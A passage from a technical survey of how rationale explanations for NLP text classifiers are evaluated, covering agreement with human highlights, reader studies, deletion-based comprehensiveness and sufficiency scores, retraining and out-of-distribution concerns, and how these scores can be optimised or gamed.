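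This method does not reduce accuracy, because the classifier is unchanged and still reads the whole text. Brinner and Zarrieß report state-of-the-art results on extracting whole paragraphs as rationales. However, the method does not guarantee by design that the prediction depends only on the selected text. It judges whether a passage mattered by how the classifier's output changes on partly faded texts, which are unlike its training data, and networks can confidently misclassify such inputs. To keep the optimiser from exploiting this weakness, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise during the search and force neighbouring words to have similar mask values.

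## Comparing the model's spans with human marks and human judgment

Researchers measure plausibility by comparing a model's rationales with human marks or by asking readers to judge them. Neither method measures how the model used the text, so the results provide only limited evidence about faithfulness.

### Three measures of overlap

Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because one extra word spoils the match but rarely changes the meaning. DeYoung and colleagues therefore give credit for partial matches. In the earlier review, "The sequel looks lovely, but the story is dull and I left before the end", annotators marked "the story is dull" and "I left before the end", nine words in all. A model might select "lovely, but the story is dull" and "left", a total of seven words.

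Token F1 compares the two selections word by word. The model selected seven words and annotators marked nine, with five in common. Precision (*P*), the share of selected words that people marked, is 5/7, or 0.71. Recall (*R*), the share of marked words that the model selected, is 5/9, or 0.56. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0.625.

Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) compares whole spans. The IOU of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words they cover together. "Lovely, but the story is dull" and "the story is dull" share four words and cover six, so their IOU is 0.67. "Left" shares one word with the five-word span "I left before the end", so their IOU is 0.2. A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span exceeds 0.5. In this example, one of the model's two spans matches and one of the two human spans has a match, so precision, recall and IOU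 F1 are all 1/2.

The two measures can give very different scores. If the model had selected the four separate words "story", "dull", "left" and "end", its precision would be 1 and its recall 4/9, for a token F1 of 0.62, almost the same as before. But its IOU F1 would be 0, because no single word covers more than a quarter of a marked passage.

Both measures need a definite selection, and a model that only scores words doesn't provide one until someone sets a threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice by using every threshold. Suppose the highest scores in the review are 0.30 for "dull", 0.15 for "lovely" and 0.12 for "left". With a threshold of 0.2, only "dull" is selected, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/9. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 adds "lovely", which is unmarked, and precision falls to 1/2. Lowering it to 0.11 adds "left", which is marked,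 giving a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/9. After continuing down to the lowest score, precision is plotted against recall and the area under the curve is measured. The area is 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one. Random scores give an area of roughly the share of marked words, which is about 0.6 for this review but about 0.2 for a typical exhaustively marked film review, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the random figure for the same dataset.

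### Agreement with the marks and accuracy on the labels

DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of Lei and colleagues' joint model, one on labels alone and one with rationale supervision. Each table cell gives the result without human rationales, then the result with them. The label score is accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Label score | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
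|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | .461 / .461 | .000 / .000 | .000 / .000 |
| BoolQ | .380 / .381 | .000 / .000 | .000 / .000 |
| Movie Reviews | .920 / .914 | .012 / .124 | .322 / .285 |
| FEVER | .718 / .719 | .000 / .218 | .000 / .234 |
| MultiRC | .648 / .655 | .000 / .271 | .000 / .456 |
| CoS-E | .476 / .477 | .000 / .255 | .000 / .331 |
| e-SNLI | .903 / .917 | .261 / .693 | .379 / .692 |

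Supervision raised IOU F1 on five of the seven datasets, while the label score changed by at most .014. On e-SNLI, IOU F1 rose from .261 to .693, and the label score only from .903 to .917. On the two datasets with the longest documents, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the model's selections did not overlap the human marks, even with supervision.

The BERT-to-BERT pipeline, whose selector learns only from the human marks, had a higher IOU F1 than the supervised joint model on every dataset except the film reviews. On CoS-E its spans matched the human marks better (.389 against .255), but, as noted earlier, it answered far fewer questions correctly.

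On the film reviews, the model trained on labels alone predicted as well as the supervised model (.920 against .914), but its IOU F1 was only .012. Its token F1 of .322 was higher than the supervised model's. It may have selected scattered words, as in the example above, or it may have selected nearly every word. If people marked about 19% of the text in the test reviews, as they did in the exhaustively marked validation reviews, a model that selected every word would have a precision of .19, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of .32.

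In both versions the predictor received only the selected words, so by the usual convention both rationales are faithful. Anyone who judged faithfulness by IOU F1 would wrongly reject the unsupervised version. Agreement scores compare the model's selection with the annotators' marks and don't measure how the model computed its label, so a faithful rationale can score low and an unfaithful one can score high.

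To examine where the extra agreement comes from, Glockner and colleagues added rationale supervision to their model that predicts from a single sentence and scored its rationales by sentence. On FEVER, rationale F1 rose from 79.7 to 91.9 and label accuracy from 90.1% to 90.7%. On MultiRC, rationale F1 rose from 21.4 to 46.1 and label accuracy from 66.8% to 69.1%, though the unsupervised runs varied widely.

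They then sorted the MultiRC predictions by label. Among the true answers that the model labelled correctly, supervision raised the share of selected sentences that people had marked from 79.4% to 86.5%. Among the false answers that it labelled correctly, the share rose from 36.2% to 80.3%. To test whether a model needs those sentences, Glockner and colleagues deleted all of them from the validation passages and gave what was left to an ordinary BERT classifier. It still recognised 81.8% of the false answers, but only 28.4% of the true ones. A classifier can label an answer false simply because nothing in the passage supports it. Supervision therefore improved agreement with the human marks more on false answers, which the classifier could usually recognise without the marked sentences.

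Glockner and colleagues also reported a stricter score, which counts a prediction only if the label is right and the model selected every sentence of one human rationale. On FEVER, supervision raised this score from 72.2% to 83.9%. On MultiRC, where every rationale has at least two sentences, their best model scored 7.1%, although it labelled 67.7% of the answers correctly. The score is better than accuracy for detecting labels that are right by luck. But as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge, a model can still select the right sentence and rely on one irrelevant word in it.

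### Readers who see only the rationale

To avoid depending on one set of marks, researchers can ask people to predict the label from the rationale alone. Jain and colleagues took 100 test examples each from the film reviews and MultiRC and showed only the rationale to three Mechanical Turk workers. The workers chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the text's readability from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the majority label with the correct one. They also included random selections of the same length, either as one continuous stretch or as separate words.

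| Text shown | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | .99 | 3.82 | .87 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | 3.88 | .69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | .87 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | .88 | 4.17 | .57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, separate words | .84 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.19 |
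| Random, contiguous | .84 | 3.80 | .65 | 3.49 |
| Random, separate words | .65 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.39 |

Readers labeled 92% of the reviews correctly from FRESH's contiguous rationales and 84% from a random stretch of the review. The random stretch covered about 30% of a review, and reviewers express their opinion throughout. FRESH's selection therefore added only eight correct labels per 100 reviews, so the .92 accuracy alone is not strong evidence of good selection. Even the advantage of eight is uncertain, because with 100 reviews it is less than two standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent.

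On MultiRC, the human rationales raised readers' accuracy to .87, so readers can do the task when they have the right passage. Every model's rationales gave much lower accuracy. FRESH's best rationales gave .69, against .65 for a random stretch of text. The contiguous rationales from Lei and colleagues' model gave .57, about the same as always choosing the more common label, but readers were slightly more confident with the Lei rationales than with FRESH's contiguous ones (2.90 against 2.78). Readability depended mostly on whether the words were adjacent. On the film reviews, a random stretch scored 3.80 for readability, practically the same as the human rationales.

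How well readers can guess a label from a rationale also depends on its length. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that can be set to any rationale length. The researchers took 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly and made ten versions of each, with 10% to 50% of the words chosen either by the model or at random. No worker saw the same review twice, so that no one could piece it together from several fragments. At 10% of the text, readers guessed the label correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% of the time from random text. Longer rationales from the model did better than random text, and the gain levelled off at about 40% of the review. Earlier studies of these reviews had mostly kept 10% to 30%.

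Random text helped readers less in Shen and colleagues' experiment than in Jain and colleagues' study. Readers given a random 30% of the text had F1 scores of .66 for negative reviews and .75 for positive ones. The sampling method probably contributed, because Jain and colleagues used one continuous stretch, whereas Shen and colleagues drew random words under a constraint that favoured continuity. A model's apparent advantage therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and this is also true of overlap scores. LimitedInk reached its reported token F1 of .34 on the film reviews by selecting half of the text. Its recall was .50, about what a random half of each review would achieve.

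If a reader labels a review correctly from a rationale, the words were enough for that reader, but the predictor may not have used them in the same way. When the prediction is wrong, a faithful rationale leads readers to the wrong answer, so it scores poorly on reader accuracy, as it does on overlap.

### Which explanation readers prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked readers to compare explanations directly. They trained two neural networks on the 1,800 marked film reviews. Both represent a review as a weighted sum of its sentences. One network learns from the human marks to estimate the probability that a sentence is a rationale, and uses that probability as the sentence's weight. The other learns its attention weights from the labels alone. The network trained with human marks labelled 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly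 and the other 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

The researchers then showed Mechanical Turk workers two copies of a review with its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in one of the networks. Workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or called them equal. A result counted only if at least two workers who had passed a control question agreed. For the 166 reviews that both networks had labelled correctly, workers preferred the supervised network's sentences in 43% of cases, those of the unsupervised network, which learned its attention weights without human marks, in 20%, and neither in 36%. The unsupervised network's weights were still useful, since workers preferred its sentences to random ones for 57% of the reviews and the random ones for 16%. In the published examples, the unsupervised network tended to highlight plot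 summary, and the supervised one highlighted opinions.

These preferences are good evidence that training on human marks produces more convincing highlights. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, because every sentence in the review contributes to the weighted sum and readers had no information about what determined the label. Strout and colleagues also noticed that, in reviews both networks mislabelled, the supervised network highlighted sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. They considered the sample too small for a conclusion. If the pattern holds, a reader would find it harder to spot the supervised network's mistakes.

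### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

Some texts, unlike film reviews, take expertise to classify. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a BERT model for legal text to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. It reached an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced dataset. They then searched for important passages by applying two methods to the trained model: MaRC, which is Brinner and Zarrieß's mask search, and ISR. ISR tries several attribution methods on each text and keeps the passages whose masking changes the classifier's output most.

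One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported the outcome, knowing which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. Another lawyer, Expert B, was unfamiliar with the cases and saw only the passages extracted by Expert A or by one of the methods. Expert B judged whether each set of passages supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed in seven.

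Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. For one Russian property dispute, Expert B commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long stretches of them. MaRC's passages came to 5,183 tokens and Expert A's marks to 3,959, so the amount of text selected does not explain the difference. In an earlier round on five other cases, the legal team had judged passages one at a time and, by majority vote, classed only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 as supportive.

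Yet MaRC had done well on automatic tests that delete or isolate the passages and measure how the classifier's probability changes. Its normalised scores were 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. ISR clearly beat random passages only on comprehensiveness. One explanation is that the classifier relies on cues without legal meaning, such as dates or turns of phrase. The passages would then be faithful but implausible, like the word "sequel" in the film review. Another is that the automatic tests may give high scores to passages that mattered little to the prediction. The lawyers judged only plausibility, so their verdict can't show which explanation is right.

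The main comparison also depends on ten cases and one judge, and the Court had found a violation in all ten. The methods' passages appeared in lower case with detached punctuation, while Expert A's kept normal formatting, so Expert B could probably tell them apart. Namazov and colleagues report that the expert work cost thousands of euros, which explains the small sample. They tried replacing Expert B with three open-weight language models, and the best agreement was a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). All three models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better.

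### Limits of agreement as a measure

People who mark the same text disagree, which puts a rough limit on the scores a model can reach. DeYoung and colleagues computed F1 for human annotators and found .87 for FEVER, .80 for the film reviews and e-SNLI, .75 for MultiRC, .65 for CoS-E and .62 for BoolQ. The pipeline's token F1 of .81 on FEVER is close to the human score, and its .70 on e-SNLI is only .10 below. The best token F1 on the film reviews in their comparison, .32, is far below the human score. A model can exceed the limit somewhat if it learns the habits of the majority, because individual annotators deviate from the majority in different ways.

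Matching the marks is also a better goal on some datasets than on others. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, gave human rationales to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and measured how accurately it predicted the labels. By this measure, the rationales were strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the personal attacks in WikiAttack. A model that reproduced the SST marks perfectly would get the top score for agreement, but its predictor might lack words it needs.

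High agreement with human marks is also less informative when a model was trained to imitate them, as the supervised joint model was on e-SNLI. Glockner and colleagues trained their unsupervised single-sentence model without human marks, and people had marked about 80% of the sentences it chose on FEVER. This is evidence that the same sentences are useful to people and to the model for judging a claim. A supervised model's agreement score cannot provide that evidence.

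## Deleting text and measuring the change in the prediction

Agreement with human marks cannot show whether a model used the words it displays. Changing the input and running the model again tests this more directly. If a classifier relied on certain words, deleting them should make it less confident in its label, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores. They offered the scores as a starting point for measuring faithfulness, and other researchers soon adopted them as standard.

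### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *x* be the complete text, *r* the rationale and *x* \ *r* the text without the rationale. Let *m* be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the complete text. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. Researchers read higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency as more faithful. A high sufficiency score therefore means that the rationale was insufficient, and some later papers reverse the sign. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale raised the label's probability.

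For example, the classifier that learned to treat sequels as bad films predicts *negative* for the review "The sequel looks lovely, but the story is dull and I left before the end". All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Rationale *r* | *m*(*x*) | *m*(*x* \ *r*) | *m*(*r*) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sequel" | .90 | .30 | .85 | .60 | .05 |
| "the story is dull" | .90 | .88 | .55 | .02 | .35 |

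Both scores are better for "sequel", which the classifier relied on but readers would reject. Comparing the two rationales with human marks would have given the opposite result.

A rationale can also score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose another classifier responds to "dull" and to "left", and either word is enough for a confident *negative*. The rationale "dull" then has a sufficiency near 0, which is good. But deleting "dull" barely changes the prediction, because "left" still supports the label, so comprehensiveness is also near 0, which is bad.

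Longer rationales have an advantage on both scores. If a system displays the complete review as its rationale, sufficiency is exactly 0 and comprehensiveness is the whole difference between the model's output for the review and its output for an empty text. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the length. Attribution methods select no words, so DeYoung and colleagues first kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked on average in that dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they then computed an average over five, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

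(1 / (|*B*| + 1)) Σₖ [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*ₖ)], for *k* = 0, …, |*B*|

Here |*B*| is 5, the number of cut-offs, and *r*ₖ contains the words above cut-off *k*. At *k* = 0 nothing is deleted, so the fall is zero. If the falls at the five cut-offs are .02, .08, .20, .40 and .62 (again invented), they add up to 1.32 and the averaged comprehensiveness is 1.32 / 6 = .22. Averaged sufficiency is calculated in the same way, except that *r*ₖ is kept instead of deleted.

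In a film review of average length, the cut-offs correspond to about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. In a CoS-E question of 28 tokens, 1% is about a quarter of a token, so the result for short texts depends partly on rounding. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, instead delete words one at a time until none is left and average over all the steps. A score of .22 in one paper is therefore not comparable with .22 in another that averages differently. All the variants use only the ranking of the words, so an attribution method that gives "dull" 0.30 and "lovely" 0.15 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, provided that the rest of the ranking agrees.

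### Attention, gradients and LIME on the ERASER datasets

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset that reads the whole text, then computed word importance scores from its attention weights, from its gradients and with LIME. LIME repeatedly deletes random groups of words from a text, records the classifier's output each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. A word's score is its weight in that linear model. Random scores served as a baseline. Each cell of the table gives the agreement with human rationales (AUPRC), then the averaged comprehensiveness.

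| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | .506 / −.002 | .016 / .046 | .014 / .006 | .014 / −.001 |
| BoolQ | .525 / .010 | .072 / .024 | .073 / .028 | .074 / .000 |
| Movie Reviews | .417 / .129 | .385 / .142 | .280 / .187 | .259 / .058 |
| FEVER | .235 / .037 | .232 / .059 | .291 / .212 | .244 / .034 |
| MultiRC | .244 / .036 | .224 / .077 | .208 / .213 | .186 / .029 |
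| CoS-E | .606 / .080 | .585 / .124 | .544 / .223 | .594 / .072 |
| e-SNLI | .395 / .105 | .416 / .180 | .513 / .437 | .357 / .081 |

Attention agreed best with the human-marked evidence on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On CoS-E, attention had a higher AUPRC than LIME (.606 compared with .544) but a lower comprehensiveness (.080 compared with .223). DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

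The CoS-E figures are weaker support than they look. People marked a large share of these short questions, so even random scores reached an AUPRC of .594, and attention beat them by only .012. The gap is much clearer on Evidence Inference, where attention reached .506 and random scores .014. Attention selected the sentences about the trial result that medical professionals had marked, but deleting them barely changed the output (−.002). However, this classifier was poor, with an F1 of .429, and no method achieved a comprehensiveness above .046 on it, so it may not have relied on any particular passage. The film reviews are perhaps the best case, because the classifier was excellent (.970). Attention agreed with people considerably more than LIME did, but its comprehensiveness was .058 lower. Their sufficiency was almost the same, at .097 and .093.

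There was no such conflict on e-SNLI, where LIME had the best agreement (.513), comprehensiveness (.437) and sufficiency (.389). Attention's sufficiency (.583) was worse than that of random words (.487). LIME was also best on all three measures on FEVER.

This comparison favours LIME, which scores words by deleting some of them and observing the classifier's output, almost the same procedure as the test. Attention weights are a by-product of the computation and are not defined by deletion. LIME's advantage is fair if deletion is the right way to define reliance, but deletion may instead distort the classifier's behaviour, in which case the distortion affects both LIME and the test.

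### Why select-then-predict models have no such scores

DeYoung and colleagues treat these models as faithful by construction and did not compute the scores for them. The scores would also have been hard to interpret. Since the predictor receives only the rationale, *m*(*x*) and *m*(*r*) are equal and sufficiency is 0 for every selector, including one that picks words at random.

Comprehensiveness has a different problem. Suppose the selector chose "the story is dull". A tester could feed the predictor the other eleven words, but the predictor trained only on short rationales, so its output for a longer text with a gap in it would reveal little about the original prediction. The tester could instead run the complete system on the shortened review. The selector might then choose "I left before the end", and the predictor would output *negative* again. Comprehensiveness would be close to 0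 even though the original prediction depended entirely on "the story is dull", because the score would have measured how much evidence the review contains.

### Deleted text is unlike the training data

The same worry applies, in a milder form, to a classifier that reads the whole text. Deleting "the story is dull" from the review leaves "The sequel looks lovely, but and I left before the end", which is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. If the probability of *negative* falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

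Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for images. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of the ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of what a classifier needs, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

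Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds this comparison into the test:

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The researchers replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, in both sets.
3. They train new networks on the altered images, five for each condition, and record the average accuracy.
4. They compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after a random ranking. A good attribution method should cause a steeper fall.

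Hooker and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with sixteen inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless inputs on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless inputs were removed, so the ordinary deletion test would have made an entirely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless inputs were gone and the first informative one was removed. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

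ROAR's drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. If researchers delete "sequel" from every review in the earlier example and retrain, the new classifier will learn from "dull" and "lovely" and probably do as well as before. ROAR would then rate "sequel" as unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. ROAR measures whether the deleted inputs contain information that the rest of the input lacks, which is a property of the data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), revised for a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias in favour of blurry attributions. Later work also found that ROAR can be misled when the pattern of deletions itself reveals the label.

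Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker's version of the objection is misplaced. For a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what caused the fall in probability. Asking how the model would have responded if such texts had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

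Hase and colleagues offer a different reason for concern. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. For inputs unlike the data, the output depends heavily on things that nobody intends an explanation to convey, such as the random numbers with which training began. They call explanations based on such outputs socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. A tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The mask token never occurs in the dictionary, so no training example determines the classifier's output for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs both give "dull" a *negative*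 probability of .95, but the first gives the mask token .50 and the second gives it .90. The importance of "dull" is then .45 in the first run and .05 in the second, even if the two classifiers agree on every word in the dictionary.

Their solution is counterfactual training. Each text in a training batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also changed the explanation scores. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for LIME and Integrated Gradients, averaged over cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

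| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, counterfactual training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

LIME stays ahead on every dataset, but its lead shrinks by 31% to 48%. On sufficiency, where lower scores are better, the ranking of methods can also change. For the ordinary SNLI models, LIME scored 20.0, worse than three search methods, which scored 11.9, 17.6 and 6.9. For the counterfactually trained models, LIME scored 27.1 and beat the same three methods, which scored 31.0, 34.0 and 28.0, though its lead over the last is within the margin of error.

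Hase and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliarity of the shortened texts strongly influences the scores. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment cannot separate it from a second effect. A model trained to find the right label from a random fragment of text learns to use whatever evidence remains, so deleting any one passage should hurt its predictions less. Some of the lower comprehensiveness may accurately reflect a model that now spreads its reliance over more words. Hase and colleagues object that Hooker's argument concerns a different model, and the same objection applies here unless the counterfactually trained model is the one people will actually use.

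The method of removing words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed random words from SNLI and SST-2 texts in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the attention mechanism or replaced them with the mask token. Cutting the words out of the sentence, the common practice, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more. These differences nearly vanished after counterfactual training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports similar sufficiency scores for cutting words out and masking them on four small models, so the choice may matter less for average scores than for accuracy when many words are removed.

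One of the five methods filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model. This should have produced the most natural texts, yet the method regularly scored more than 10 points below the best one, perhaps because fluent filler adds evidence of its own. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) returns to this idea with a much stronger model. Instead of deleting words at random, as LIME does, it has a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite only the masked words. Some rewrites must preserve the predicted label and others must push it towards a different one. The method agreed better with human marks than ordinary LIME on all three datasets, by 34% on SST-2 and 135% on CoLA, and slightly better than Integrated Gradients on SST-2 (.681 against .665, where .5 is chance). Agreement with human marks measures plausibility, though Mihaila and colleagues present the result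 as an improvement in fidelity. They did not report whether the new importance scores predict the classifier's behaviour better, and they tested only 150 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

### The model's default answer

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton et al.) begins with a harmless WikiAttack comment, "makes sense. have a good one", in which annotators marked nothing. RoBERTa's probability for "no attack" is only .029 lower for an empty text than for the full comment, so the empty rationale has almost perfect sufficiency. Any other rationale for this comment would probably look sufficient too.

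To correct for this, Carton and colleagues measure how far the probability falls when the model receives no text at all. They call this the null difference:

*N* = max(0, *m*(*x*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty text. Then they express both scores as a share of it. With comprehensiveness and sufficiency as defined above, and negative falls set to 0, their formulas reduce to

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / *N*

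normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / *N*

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An empty rationale has a sufficiency of exactly *N*, so its normalised sufficiency is 0, no matter how strongly the model favours the label by default.

Normalising changed some conclusions. On FEVER, deleting the human rationale affected "refuted" predictions more than "supported" ones before normalising, but not after. Carton and colleagues attributed the original difference to the model's bias. Without normalising, it could have been taken as a sign that refuting evidence is harder to replace. On the film reviews and MultiRC, human rationales for negative reviews and false answers were still more comprehensive after normalising than those for the opposite labels, so the model's default answer cannot explain the difference there.

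The raw scores are also unsuitable for comparing models, because a less accurate model can score better. Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales with four kinds of classifier. On five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler methods, although RoBERTa was the most accurate.

Some low sufficiency scores do result from bad rationales. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, annotators marked a sentence that gives the date but refers to the album only as "It". Without the title, RoBERTa's probability fell sharply, as it should have. Other low scores result from the model's limitations. Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences about a man on a couch. Those two words would convince a person, but the sufficiency was again close to the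 worst possible. Carton and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa not having learned that the words contradict each other, but it had also never trained on pairs of isolated words, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Normalisation does not solve this problem, because *m*(∅) is the output for a text that never occurs in training. It also becomes unstable when the null difference is small. If *N* is .03, a change in sufficiency from .01 to .02 halves the normalised score, from .67 to .33. Carton and colleagues therefore also plot fidelity curves, which show how the scores decline as more and more of a rationale's words are removed at random. A slow decline means that the rationale contains redundant words, and a steep decline means that its words depend on each other. Human rationales for the three classification tasks were more redundant, and less interdependent, than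 those for tasks that compare a document with a question or claim.

### Optimising the scores directly

If a high score meant a good explanation, one could skip LIME and search directly for the ranking with the highest score. Zhou and Shah ran this search, optimising comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, since comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so their program uses beam search. It tries every word as the most important one and keeps the 100 best choices. It then tries each remaining word in second place, again keeps the 100 best partial rankings, and continues until every word has a rank. This works because the averaged score is a sum with one term for each number of deleted words, so a partial ranking already has a partial score.

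On film-review sentences from SST, the search scored .740 on comprehensiveness and .020 on sufficiency. LIME, the best of the established methods, scored .682 and .033, and random rankings scored .218 and .212. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, and LIME took 4.75.

A measure can stop being a good measure once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law), so Zhou and Shah tested their search in several ways. When they deleted words from the most important down, the label changed after 25.2% of the words with their rankings and 28.1% with LIME's. Deleting only the top word changed the label in 25.0% of cases, against 25.5% for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings to see whether the search had found brittle combinations. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' but stayed highest. Its results were competitive, though mixed, on sentences in which the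 researchers had planted the cause of the label. They see little sign of overfitting and recommend their method to practitioners.

Most of these checks also delete text, so they share the assumption behind the original scores. They can rule out overfitting to one formula but not a flaw in deletion itself. Hase and colleagues tried drawing random selections of words and keeping the one with the best score. With every method allowed about 1,000 runs of the model, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If a thousand random tries can find a selection that preserves the prediction, such selections can't be very rare, so a good sufficiency score alone doesn't show that the selected words are the ones the model used.

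Zhou and Shah search for a better explanation of a fixed model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did the reverse. They left the explanations and predictions alone and changed how the model treats fragments. Writing out the combined score shows why this is possible:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)] − [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)] = *m*(*r*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)

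The prediction for the complete text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the model's outputs for two fragments that it will not receive in normal use.

Hsia and colleagues trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input is an original text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed. Original texts go to the ordinary classifier. For a rationale on its own, the program outputs a probability of 1 for the predicted class, and for a text without its rationale it outputs 0. On the film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from .18 to .89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. The score of random highlights rose from .01 to .65, far above the .38 that LIME achieved with the ordinary classifier alone. That classifier still gave the predicted class an average probability of 77.7% after the highlighted tenth of a review was removed,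 so the score could rise a lot without the explanations getting any better.

A wrapper like this is deliberate cheating that anyone inspecting the system would find, but a model could drift towards the same behaviour if its training rewards the scores. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) adds comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the training loss, along with rationale supervision. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency terms train the classifier itself, so that its probability falls when the rationale is removed and holds when only the rationale remains. The classifier could learn to base its predictions on the selected words, which is the aim, or it could learn to treat fragments differently from whole texts, as the wrapper does. Either would score well, and UNIREX's 32.9% average gain over the strongest earlier methods is measured partly with the same scores that it optimises.

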